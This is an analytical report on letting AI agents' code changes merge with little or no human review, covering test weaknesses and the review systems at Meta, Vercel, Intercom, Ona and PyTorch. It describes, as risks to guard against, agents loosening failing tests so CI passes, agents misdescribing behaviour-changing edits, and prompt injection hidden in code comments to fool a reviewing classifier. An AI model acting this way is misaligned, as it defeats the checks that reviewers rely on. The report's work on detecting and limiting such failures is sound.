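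A flaky test passes or fails by chance on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing or a network connection. Many teams rerun a failed test and accept the first pass. Suppose a change lets two customers buy the last item in stock, and the fault shows in half of all test runs. With up to three tries, the change is rejected only if all three fail, so it passes 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single run.

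Teams have a good reason to retry, though. If a project has 200 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% of runs will fail on good code. Developers who see that every day learn to rerun the tests without checking why they failed, and an agent with permission to restart CI can do the same much faster.

Finally, a check may never have run. Teams often skip slow tests when a change seems unrelated to them, and a badly written rule for choosing tests can skip relevant ones. A test program that crashes before it starts may report no failures, and a carelessly written script may count that as a pass. On GitHub, a job skipped because of a condition in its workflow counts as passed, even if the ruleset requires that job. Passes can also be recorded falsely, as in the Bashi AI case.

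### Better tests and what they cost

The agent that writes a change should not control the tests that decide whether that change merges. The simplest protection is the web shop's rule that a person must approve any edit to those tests, though this takes up Robin's time.

Hiding some tests gives stronger protection, since an agent can't write code to suit a test it has never seen. CI can store them where the agent can't reach them and report only whether the patch passed. But somebody has to write them, and the SWE-bench audit shows how easily a hidden test can require a detail that nobody mentioned. Cognition deals with this by having a language model adapt the tests to each patch's function names and wording, but that model can also make mistakes. The agent also learns less from a failure it can't inspect. An easier option is to have a second agent write tests from the issue alone, though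 it may misread the issue in the same way as the first if both run on the same model.

Hidden tests are much easier to get for finished work. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a private benchmark that the data company made from 65 of its own merged pull requests, using the tests that came with them. Changes spanning both Java and C++ passed in 55% of trials, compared with 80% for Java alone. A team could use figures like these to decide which issues an agent may take, but they don't help check a patch for a new issue, which has no tests yet.

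A team can automate GitHub's rule that a new test must fail on the old code, as FrontierCode does, with one extra test run. The rule catches tests that would pass whatever the agent did, but not tests that are too narrow. The shop's "stay signed in" test would correctly fail on the old code, but it wouldn't check what happens to customers who left the box unticked.

Measuring test coverage of the changed lines is another easy check. Suppose the tests run 8,000 of a program's 10,000 lines, and an agent adds 50 lines without a test. Total coverage falls from 80% to 79.6%, which a rule that tolerates a drop of one percentage point would allow. Coverage of the changed lines is 0%, which makes the missing test obvious. But any coverage rule counts the lines that tests run, whether or not the tests check the results, so an agent can satisfy it with a test that calls every function without checking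 what it returns.

Mutation testing addresses that weakness. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and checks whether any test fails. For example, the shop might offer free delivery on orders of €50 or more, with one test for an order of €20 and another for €80. The tool changes "€50 or more" to "more than €50" and both tests still pass, so the team learns that no test covers an order of exactly €50.

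The main drawback is computing time. With 200 planted faults and five minutes of tests for each, a run takes nearly 17 hours. Limiting it to the changed lines and the tests that run them might leave ten faults at 30 seconds each, or five minutes. Some planted faults don't change what the program does, so somebody also has to separate those from real gaps in the tests. And since the tool can only alter existing code, it can't detect code the agent forgot to write. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues covered part of that gap by hand. They had each task writer act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to get an incomplete solution past the grader.

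For flaky tests, a sensible rule is that nobody, human or agent, may retry a failed check without recording a reason. Better still, CI can test for flakiness automatically by running the failed test ten times on the main branch without the change. A test that already failed half the time would pass all ten runs only about once in 1,000 cases, so ten passes point to the new code. This takes ten runs of one test, plus someone's time to repair the flaky tests it finds. For skipped checks, the gate can keep a list of expected checks and treat any missing or skipped result as a failure, though this means running some tests that a change didn't need.

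### Comparing tests with human reviewers

Defenders of automatic merging can fairly reply that human reviewers miss defects too. METR's figures partly support this. The maintainers in its study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so either the earlier reviewers let too much through or the later ones were too strict. Cognition found that patches merged by open-source projects often mishandled unusual cases, and one of its automated audits discovered a security hole in merged code. In the Microsoft study, only a small share of review comments concerned defects.

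None of this settles whether human review is worth the effort, because a reviewer who misses many defects may still catch the ones that tests let through. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that had passed every test, saying that they did not work, which suggests that human review adds something. But the study didn't independently check whether the maintainers were right, and it couldn't count the faults they missed.

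A fair comparison would start with patches from a current agent that pass the tests, on issues like those teams give to agents. The experimenters would randomly assign each patch to merge on tests alone, after review by an agent or after review by a person, with the same chance to revise after feedback. A separate panel, unaware of the assignment, would then look for faults in everything that merged. Because counting reverts alone would miss too much, the experimenters would also follow the changes for some months and record incidents, repairs, good patches wrongly rejected and hours spent reviewing.

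Such a trial could be fairly small if the panel's findings were the main measure. If 15% of patches that pass the tests are unsound and a human reviewer stops half of the unsound ones, about 280 patches in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that measured production incidents would have to be much larger, because incidents are much rarer. If they followed 1% of unreviewed changes and 0.5% of reviewed ones, each group would need about 4,700 patches, which is more than most teams could spare for an experiment.

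## Meta: scoring each change by risk

Meta has enough changes to run a trial of that size, but it has not published one for changes that merge without human review. It has published the fullest account so far of how such a system works. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day and merges many of them with no human review. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a pull request, and "landing" is its word for merging.) The web shop's rules depended on which files a change touched. RADAR's decisions also depend on who or what wrote the change, how earlier changes from the same source turned out, and a trained model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause a production incident.

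### More code than people could read

In one year, the average size in lines of code of the changes that Meta's developers merged grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, the average developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code (2.059 × 1.51). Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. Reviewers didn't keep up. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

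*Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RACER, one of Meta's agents, which searches the company's code for outdated functions, insecure patterns, unused code and functions with too many branches. It records each finding as a task in the company's tracker. A developer can assign a task to RACER, or RACER can pick one itself. It then follows a runbook, a prewritten prompt with the instructions and limits for one type of change. Meta had more than 500 runbooks at the time of the study. The agent edits the code, compiles it, runs checks and tries again if something fails.

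Automatic merging is safer for these tasks than for the web shop's issues, partly because strangers can't write the tasks, which removes the most obvious route for a prompt injection. Most of the tasks should also leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so the existing tests are a fairly good check, as they are for version bumps. RADAR's record with RACER is therefore better evidence about routine upkeep than about fixing bugs that customers report.

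At first, a person had to approve every change RACER wrote. Reviewers faced what Mockus and colleagues call a "wall of diffs", and the researchers thought it essential to reward them for working through it. Of the RACER changes that merged, 35% went in exactly as the agent had written them, and developers spent only about 4% as much time on each of these as on a change written by hand. Adams and colleagues later put the share that merged without human revisions at 59%, with about 3,000 RACER changes merging each week. Reviewers also rejected some changes outright, so neither figure shows that the reviews were useless.

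METR's maintainers often complained about clumsy code, but RACER's changes seem to have done well in that respect. In the two months after a clean-up, the time developers needed for later changes fell at least as much in files RACER had tidied as in files people had tidied. However, two months is short, and human reviewers had approved all those RACER changes.

### Which changes can qualify

RADAR sorts changes by source and applies different conditions to each source. The thresholds below are percentiles of the risk score. At P20, for example, only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores qualify.

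| Source of the change | What reviews it before the merge | Usual threshold | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always makes the same edit | Nothing | None | People have approved the script |
| Script that uses a language model | Reviewer agent | P20 | People have approved its configuration |
| RACER runbook | Reviewer agent | P20, or P50 with a strong safety record | Clean 60-day record, daily cap |
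| Human author | Reviewer agent | P5 | Eligible author, no blocked files |

A runbook qualifies if, over the previous 60 days, it merged a minimum number of changes, caused no production incidents, and had few changes reverted or rejected by human reviewers. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment if one has a history of reverts.

Because incidents are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety unless it covers many changes. A runbook that causes an incident once in 1,000 changes has about a 90% chance of making 100 changes without one (0.999¹⁰⁰), and still a 14% chance of making 2,000 without one. Reverts and rejections are more common and give an earlier warning. But people can only reject changes they look at, so once most of a runbook's changes merge automatically, its rejection rate will stay low even if their quality drops. Reverts and incidents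 are then the main warning signs.

Daily caps limit the damage in the meantime. They range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, and runbooks with good safety records get the highest limits. If a model update made 1% of a runbook's changes faulty, a cap of 10 would let in about one fault every ten days, while a cap of 2,000 would let in 20 a day.

Meta also keeps a denylist of runbooks whose changes can never merge automatically, because the runbooks have caused incidents or deal with sensitive areas. A related rule excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't change the test infrastructure without human oversight. But a name is only a rough guide to what a runbook does, so one called "repair failing builds" could edit tests and still qualify for automatic merging.

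### One change on its way through

Suppose a runbook for removing unused code has a strong record, and RACER uses it to delete a function that formats dates in an old style. RADAR first applies fixed rules, which exclude changes to open-source code, code that already requires extra reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting. The change's risk score must then fall in the lower half.

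A reviewer agent then reads the edited lines and sorts each edit into categories. Safe categories include removing unused code, reformatting, updating documentation and adding logging or tests. Warning signs include bugs, security holes, slow code, large structural changes and anything that would take a lot of effort to review. A change with even one warning sign goes to a person. If there are none, the agent must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

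An approved change merges after a set period, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails any of the checks goes to a human reviewer. After the merge, Meta typically releases code in stages, starting with a small part of its systems, while engineers watch the logs so they can undo a bad release quickly.

A hidden dependency like the one behind the web shop's rounding error could still get past every check. For example, a rarely used report that no test runs might find the date function through a setting stored outside the code. The edit would then look like an ordinary clean-up, and Meta might discover the mistake only during the staged release or when somebody opens the report.

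It is hard to judge how much the last two safeguards add, because Adams and colleagues don't report how often the agent wrongly accepted a change or how often anyone objects during the delay. An agent that rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 isn't necessarily right 80% of the time. Thousands of changes are approved each day, so probably most of them merge without anyone opening them.

The number of layers also varies within Meta, because each organisation can set its own thresholds. One organisation has loosened the threshold for agents' changes so far that the risk score has practically no effect, and relies on the reviewer agent instead.

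### What the risk score can tell apart

Meta developed its Diff Risk Score for code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when some teams used to block changes to major parts of the code. Before Meta had a statistical model, experts listed the paths they considered most important, much as the web shop did in its CODEOWNERS file. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested those lists on past changes. The lists would have flagged 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of outages. A model that flagged the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%. Its strongest predictor was whether a change touched a file involved in an earlier outage, followed by whether the change touched core services and how many lines it altered.

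A team that relies only on a list of paths, even one written by experts, could therefore miss many of its dangerous changes. Meta used the model in the winter of 2023 and flagged only 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, developers merged 42% more changes and outages fell by 52%, though other things may also have changed between the two winters.

The current score comes from a version of Llama, Meta's language model. As Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, engineers trained it on past changes, each labeled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it had not. A new change's risk score is the model's predicted probability that its label is 1. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) lists 19 uses for these risk tools, including choosing which tests to run. Few companies could copy this approach, because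 it requires records that link each incident to the change that caused it. A simpler method, covered in the next section, is to have a language model sort changes into two classes.

To illustrate what the score can do, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 1,000 changes would cause an incident (an assumed figure, chosen for easy arithmetic), the result looks like this:

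| Group | Changes | Would cause an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 94 of the 100 flagged changes are harmless, and four of the ten harmful changes are not flagged. The score is good enough for deciding where an extra reviewer would help most, but it would be a poor basis for merging the other 900 changes without further checks.

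RADAR's stricter thresholds use the low-risk end of the ranking, and this example gives little information about that end. If the four missed changes are spread evenly among the 900, about two are in the safest 500 and one is in the safest 200, so both groups have the same incident rate of 0.44%. Tightening the threshold from P50 to P20 would then reduce the number of automatic merges without making them safer on average. The real score probably does better, but a model that is good at identifying the most dangerous changes isn't necessarily good at distinguishing fairly safe ones from very safe ones.

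A percentile threshold also sets the share of changes that qualify, not how risky they are. If agents began writing riskier code across the company and Meta recalculated its thresholds from recent changes, half of all changes would still fall below P50.

### Stricter rules for human authors

RADAR also reviews changes that people write. The author must have an eligible job, such as software engineer or data scientist, or have made more than ten changes in the past year. The author must also belong to a team with an on-call rotation. Interns become eligible after 60 days. CI results must be acceptable, and the change must not touch certain files or contain certain phrases. A change that meets these conditions then goes through risk scoring and the reviewer agent.

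An author whose change passes can merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards, though any fault the review finds will already be in the main branch. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to skip the later review too. The author can always wait for a human reviewer before merging.

The default threshold for human authors is P5, so a change at the 30th percentile can merge automatically if a proven runbook produced it, but not if an experienced engineer wrote it. Adams and colleagues say only that the two kinds of change differ in risk and volume. A likely reason for the different thresholds is that a runbook makes the same kind of edit thousands of times, so its past changes are a good guide to its next one, while an engineer may tidy a comment one day and rewrite a payment system the next.

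However, the default may not describe common practice. The latest share of changes passing this stage was 26.31%, far above 5%. Either some organisations have loosened the threshold, or the figure counts only changes that had already met other conditions.

### Safe changes or safe reviewing?

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. This is strong evidence that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes without human review and with few serious failures. It is much weaker evidence that RADAR reviews those changes as well as people would, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble.

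Suppose routine clean-ups cause one incident per 100,000 changes when people review them, and all other changes cause one per 1,000. The company switches the clean-ups to automated review, and their incident rate doubles to one per 50,000. That is still one fiftieth of the rate for other changes, so automated review could double the risk of clean-ups and still produce a ratio as good as RADAR's.

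Meta's researchers had encountered this kind of selection bias before. In their study of code freezes, Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause outages. They explained this by saying that engineers often sense which changes are dangerous and review and test them more, but some still fail. Someone who mistook the correlation for causation would conclude that teams should review less, and comparing RADAR's changes with those that people review could lead to the same mistake.

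The evidence closest to a fair comparison is in a footnote. Experts examined all the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is ambiguous. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experts worked for Meta and already knew what had gone wrong.

The published rates also cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it did merge, the rates for merged changes would be about 1.6 times the published ones. Their revert rate would then be just over half the rate for other changes, and their incident rate about 1/31 of it. These differences would still be large, but rates for the changes merged without human review should have been reported separately, because those changes matter most here.

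Adams and colleagues also studied what happened when Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but the paper doesn't give the earlier rate, so readers can't tell how much difference the new threshold made. The paper also says safety did not get worse, but its revert and incident figures cover the whole period and don't separate the results before and after the change.

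An invented example shows why that comparison is necessary. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 changes would cause an incident: 1 in the safest quarter, 5 in the next quarter and 94 in the riskier half. Moving the threshold from P25 to P50 raises the number of harmful changes that can merge automatically from 1 to 6. But changes below the new threshold still cause incidents at only about one sixteenth the rate of the rest, so a company that looked only at that ratio might think nothing had gone wrong.

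Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because no time can fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%. The time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by a more plausible 35%. Selection also affects these figures, because simple changes are usually quicker to review, whoever reviews them.

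The paper acknowledges many of its limits. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and other policies may have changed at the same time as the threshold. Developers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and they revert some changes only as a precaution. Meta also has extensive automated tests and releases code in stages, so a company without these might get worse results from the same rules. The paper is less convincing when it says that the loss of knowledge-sharing is acceptable so far, because it bases this on a network analysis that it doesn't report.

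Meta could partly answer the question by sending a random sample of approved changes to human reviewers as well. If developers revert 1% of the changes that humans review, detecting a revert rate of 1.2% among the others would take about 43,000 changes in each group, or less than four days of RADAR's peak volume. Detecting an increase in incidents from one in 100,000 changes to one in 50,000 would take more than two million changes in each group.

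### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Meta has also run a randomised trial on high-risk changes to test whether more human attention helps. Over five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. About half went through normal review. For the rest, the system also assigned a recommended reviewer and showed a warning if the author tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could resolve it by getting approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a way to switch the change off quickly. They could also ignore the warning if they gave a reason.

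The extra reviewer led to somewhat more discussion. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments and 9% more long ones, and authors produced 5% more versions of their changes. Authors abandoned 13% more changes, although reviewers did not formally reject significantly more. The number of changes that ended with a risk score below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. These are relative increases, so if 30% of changes had ended below the threshold under normal review, about 33% would have done so with the extra reviewer. The time from publishing a change to closing it rose by only 0.45%.

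Because Meta assigned the changes at random, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than RADAR's safety record. But the outcomes are only indirect signs of better review. The risk score comes from the same model that flagged the change, and authors may learn to lower it without making the code safer. An abandoned change may have been dangerous, or it may have been useful but no longer worth the trouble. Reviewers' active reading time rose by less than 1%, or less than six seconds for a ten-minute review, so a large improvement in finding faults seems unlikely.

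The study did not measure incidents, although it may have been large enough to detect a change in their rate. If 0.6% of these high-risk changes caused an incident under normal review, groups of this size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 0.3%. Meta already records which changes cause incidents, so its researchers could still compare the groups. They say they plan to study longer-term outcomes.

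Some engineers complained that the recommended reviewers didn't know the code well enough, so Meta built a new recommender that gave more weight to recent, substantial work on the relevant files and with the author. In a second trial, with 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%, the reviewers it recommended commented about 10% more and approved about 8% more changes than those the old system chose. Final risk scores didn't improve significantly. It also isn't clear that more approvals are a good sign, since a reviewer who knows the author well may understand the change better or may simply trust the author more.

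### PyTorch's open version

PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, has adapted RADAR. Its May 2026 guide to AI coding (PyTorch, 2026) described a planned open version that would approve only changes by maintainers who could already approve edits to the files concerned. The stated aim was to save time on easy-to-review changes without lowering the standard for merging. The system was in use by November under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

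The guide is stricter about agents than Meta is. It says that authors who use AI instead of writing code by hand should read every line, and it bars unreviewed AI code from PyTorch's main repository. It also says that anyone who wants agents to work through a long list of issues should first get broad agreement that the fixes are worth the reviewers' time. Under these rules, GreenLight can replace the second human reader of a change, but the author must still read it first, whereas RADAR may merge a RACER change that no human has read.

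Replacing the second reviewer still weakens the separation of duties, because someone who steals one maintainer's account might only have to make a malicious change look harmless. Meta's own RADAR avoids this risk in public projects because it doesn't approve changes to open-source code. GreenLight is also open source, so an attacker can study how it works before trying to get a change past it.

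## Vercel, Intercom and Ona: letting an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes

Companies without Meta's incident records can still sort changes by risk. Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a general-purpose language model to label each pull request as high or low risk, and lets an agent approve the low-risk ones. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, explain how the system works and give enough figures to check some of their conclusions.

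The repository holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. A person used to have to approve every one, and the average pull request took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review. The team found that 52% of those approvals had no comment and that 18% had taken less than five minutes.

The figures are not enough to support Phamous and colleagues' conclusion that mandatory review was already "theater", because a reviewer who reads a sound change carefully may also have nothing to write. Vercel is not unusual, either. Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. Pull request authors also pushed more new commits after such approvals, which suggests that some of the approvals came too early.

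### Two labels

Vercel's classifier, which runs on Google's Gemini, receives each change's title, description and changed lines. It labels a change high risk if the change affects authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes include styling, other interface work, documentation, tests, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and features that are still switched off.

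The model must fill in four fields in a fixed order: quotations from the changed lines, a reason, a summary of the changes and, last, the label. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so the quotations and the reason can inform the label. If the label came first, the rest would only justify a choice already made. In Vercel's example, the model quotes a line that sets a colour to a shade of grey, notes that only the visual theme changes, and labels the change low-risk. An ordinary program could check that each quotation appears in the change, though Phamous and colleagues mention no such check.

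Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to files with a code owner always need human review. Each assessment costs about 5.4 cents, so the weekly bill of $51 covers about 940 assessments, or roughly two for each pull request.

The label estimates how much harm a mistake could do, not whether the change contains one. Vercel automatically approves changes with a low label, and Phamous and colleagues describe no separate agent that must look for bugs first. CI and the author are therefore the main checks on whether the code in these changes works. Counting test edits as low risk is a weakness because an agent could loosen a failing test to get CI to pass and have the edit approved automatically, unless the test had a code owner.

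### When the classifier is unsure or misled

If the model fails to answer or returns an invalid form, the pull request goes to a human reviewer. But the form has no label for "unsure". Phamous and colleagues say they tuned the classifier to prefer unnecessary reviews over missed dangers, yet it also defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This default works poorly for changes that are dangerous because they omit something. For example, a developer might add a page that displays invoices but forget to check who is requesting them. Each line would look ordinary, so the model would have nothing to quote as evidence of risk. A third label that also sent the change to a person would help, provided the model could identify uncertain cases.

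Vercel's classifier flags 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, but only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. About one security change in 12 is labeled low risk, though some of those will touch files that need an owner's approval anyway. Phamous and colleagues don't say how many changes these percentages are based on, or who decided which changes were about security.

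Authors can mislead the classifier without meaning to, because they write the title and description themselves. An author agent may confidently describe an edit as a tidy-up when the edit changes what the program does. An attacker could also hide instructions in a code comment or in invisible characters. Vercel removes invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and tests the classifier against three kinds of prompt injection whenever it deploys a new version. The classifier also has no tools and can return only two labels, so an attacker can't use it to run a command or leak a password.

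An attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk, and if that worked, only CI and the two fixed rules could block it. Phamous and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that the worst result of a successful attack would be the approval of one low-risk change. They do admit that no single defence is reliable, and cite research in which attackers defeated 12 published defences with success rates of 71% to 100%.

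### Testing the labels before they counted

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. The team spent about three weeks comparing them with its own judgement and revising the prompt. In the second, an agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could click a link to report a mistake. Confirmed mistakes became test cases. A low-risk label counted as an approval only in the third phase.

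A silent phase like this takes little effort and lets a team find bad labels before any merge depends on them. It has also become easier to arrange, because every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub doesn't count that assessment toward merge requirements, so a team could record the assessments for a few weeks before deciding whether to turn on Copilot's approvals.

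Vercel also decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks (returning the live service to an earlier version) exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team came to dislike the system. The revert limit was loose. If it applied to all changes, and the unreviewed 58% caused the whole increase, the revert rate for those changes would have had to rise by about six percentage points (3.4 ÷ 0.58) to end the experiment. But Vercel also had a stricter test for the unreviewed changes alone, that their revert rate should almost certainly be below 1%.

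### What happened to the unreviewed changes

The trial covered 1,184 low-risk pull requests. Of these, 671 merged without human review, while colleagues reviewed the other 513 even though the rules no longer required it. Vercel reverted none of the 671 and two of the 513.

As with Meta's runbooks, a record with no reverts is stronger evidence when it covers more changes. If the true revert rate is p, the chance of seeing no reverts in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 changes and a true rate of 3%, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean record of 100 changes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by n, which gives 0.45% for Vercel's 671 changes. Phamous and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula and get 0.6%.

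Nobody assigned changes at random to the 513 reviewed changes that they call a control group. Authors probably asked for review when they had doubts about a change. Even with random assignment, two reverts would be too few for a useful comparison. If review made no difference, both would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time (513/1,184 × 512/1,183). The true revert rate for reviewed changes could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.4%, so skipping review could still make reverts several times as likely. The results do show that reverts of low-risk changes are rare with or without review.

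Vercel's reviewers formally asked for corrections on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. If the 671 unreviewed changes were similar to the reviewed ones, reviewers would have sent back about 6 of them if the 0.9% is a share of reviewed changes only, or about 14 if it is a share of all low-risk changes. Vercel reverted none of the 671, so any such faults were probably minor, or somebody fixed them in a later change.

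The gain in speed is clearer. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. Half of the unreviewed changes merged within 30 minutes, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed ones, though simpler changes would probably have merged sooner anyway.

The headline figure of 58% may refer only to low-risk changes, or the share of all changes that skipped review may have risen after the trial. In the trial, 671 of 1,184 low-risk changes (57%) skipped review, so the share of all changes must have been smaller. It was about 46% if the 261 high-risk changes that Phamous and colleagues mention come from the same period.

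Vercel's figures also give some evidence on whether people review better when they have less to read. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The lighter load may explain this rise, but so may the warning that Vercel's agent now posts on every high-risk change. The share of high-risk changes that people approved hastily fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

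Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of the rollbacks during the experiment to an automatically approved change. One rollback followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled that change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

### Intercom: from fixed rules to a panel of agents

Intercom, a customer-support software company since renamed Fin, first used fixed rules rather than a classifier to approve changes automatically. According to Fin's *Webinar Q&A*, these rules accepted only low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation and tests. Starting this way gave the company time to agree on the principle of automatic approval with its auditors before a language model made any decisions.

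The current approver looks for faults as well as judging risk. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes separate agents that check whether the description is clear, whether the code does what the description promises, and whether it is safe, logically correct and consistent with the company's practices. They also trace a change's effects on other files. In a test on old pull requests, the system flagged a harmless-looking one-line wording change because the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

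In May 2026 the approver refused any change of more than 150 lines in the main repository, however favourable the agents' findings. An Intercom engineer said in the DX talk *Doubling the productivity of your engineering team using AI* that the approver also refuses changes that lack a test or that affect heavily used code or critical database transactions.

Before launch, people graded a sample of pull requests, and the team went ahead once the AI approver made the same decision in more than nine cases out of ten. How much this agreement means depends on how often people reject changes. If they reject 30 out of 1,000, a program that approves everything agrees with them 97% of the time but misses all 30. A better test would count how many of the rejected changes the approver also rejects.

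Rewind, a backup company, had the same difficulty. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, reports that people agreed with about 99% of its agent's approvals, above the 90% the company had required before giving the agent authority. But the agent posted its verdicts on the pull requests even during the trial week, so reviewers could see them before giving their own.

Intercom then let its approver handle just over 100 real changes and reverted none of them. By the calculation above, the true revert rate could still have been as high as 3%. The pilot ruled out a rate as high as the 5.39% that Intercom reports for human-written backend code, the code that runs on its servers, but it could not rule out a smaller problem. Intercom reverts 0.53% of AI-written backend changes. If automatic approval had doubled that rate, a pilot of 100 changes would still have had a 34% chance of no reverts.

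In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 changes written by Claude and accepted by the approver went to production. Fin's *2×*, an account by the company's technology chief, reports that 19.2% of all merged pull requests were approved without a human reviewer. Of these, 86% changed 20 lines or fewer, and the median time to merge was 14.6 minutes, compared with 75.8 minutes across the company.

Intercom's best-known result is that it reverts AI-written backend code about a tenth as often as human-written code. The company presents this as evidence for automatic approval, but the figure compares code by who wrote it, regardless of who approved it. Agents drove over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so if these figures cover similar periods, people approved about four in five of the agents' changes, and the result mostly reflects AI-written code that a person accepted. The few changes that engineers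 still write by hand may also be unusually difficult. Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% over 11 months, but automatic approval had been running for only a few weeks of that period.

The technology chief wanted AI to approve more than half of all pull requests by the end of April. In a webinar in May, Fin engineers showed that only 36% of changes in the main repository passed the safety check, so the AI could approve at most 36% there unless the company relaxed the check or engineers wrote safer changes. Honeycomb's *Fin's CTO on Building Great Engineering Organizations in the AI Era*, a later interview, refers only to "a meaningful share".

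The webinar also showed why a team that updates its model without retesting can't rely on its pilot's results. When the engineers tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, two of the agents, including the one that checks safety, did worse on a set of old changes that people had graded, so the engineers kept the old model for both. Most of their other comparisons were inconclusive because they had graded too few changes.

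Intercom also relies on finding faults quickly after the merge. A merged change reaches production in about 12 minutes, and its author must watch it go live. According to Intercom's *Doing the right thing when things go wrong*, a rollback takes a little under two minutes. A quick rollback limits the harm from a fault that breaks a page at once, but a slow leak of personal data might not show up on any chart the author is watching.

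### Ona: automatic approval with a person on the merge button

Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, started by spending two weeks looking for pull requests on which its human reviewers had added nothing beyond approval (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). These tended to be small changes that passed their tests and did not touch sensitive code or infrastructure.

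The resulting policy sets six conditions for a low-risk change. The change must alter fewer than 1,000 lines and must not touch database migrations, infrastructure and CI settings, login and permission logic, audit logs and monitoring, or the files that define how programs exchange data. Authors may not classify their own changes, since they would be tempted to call them low risk. An agent checks the conditions and reviews the code, and it can send a change to a person even if the change meets all of them. The head of product design and engineering must approve any edit to the conditions or the agent's prompt, and any switch to another model.

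The two weeks of observation were a sensible way to find candidates, but they only showed where reviewers left no feedback, and the code there could still have had faults. Stark also takes confidence from engineers accepting 88% of the agent's comments. That suggests the comments are usually reasonable, but the figure doesn't count the faults the agent fails to mention, which are an approver's most serious errors.

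At Ona, a person must always merge the change, which Stark calls the system's "trust anchor". A named employee therefore takes responsibility for each merge, but this doesn't guarantee a second reader, because the person who merges is often the author. Stark attributes the gain in speed to engineers getting an approval within minutes, while they still have the change in mind, and merging it immediately.

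The typical wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of pull requests merged in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149. Stark also lists a tripling of weekly deployments, from 329 to 1,037, but those figures are the merged pull requests divided by four. Engineers had also begun to write smaller pull requests, so the rise in merges overstates how much more work they finished. Ona published no figures on reverts or incidents, so its results are evidence only about speed.

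### Customer.io: more evidence for more complex changes

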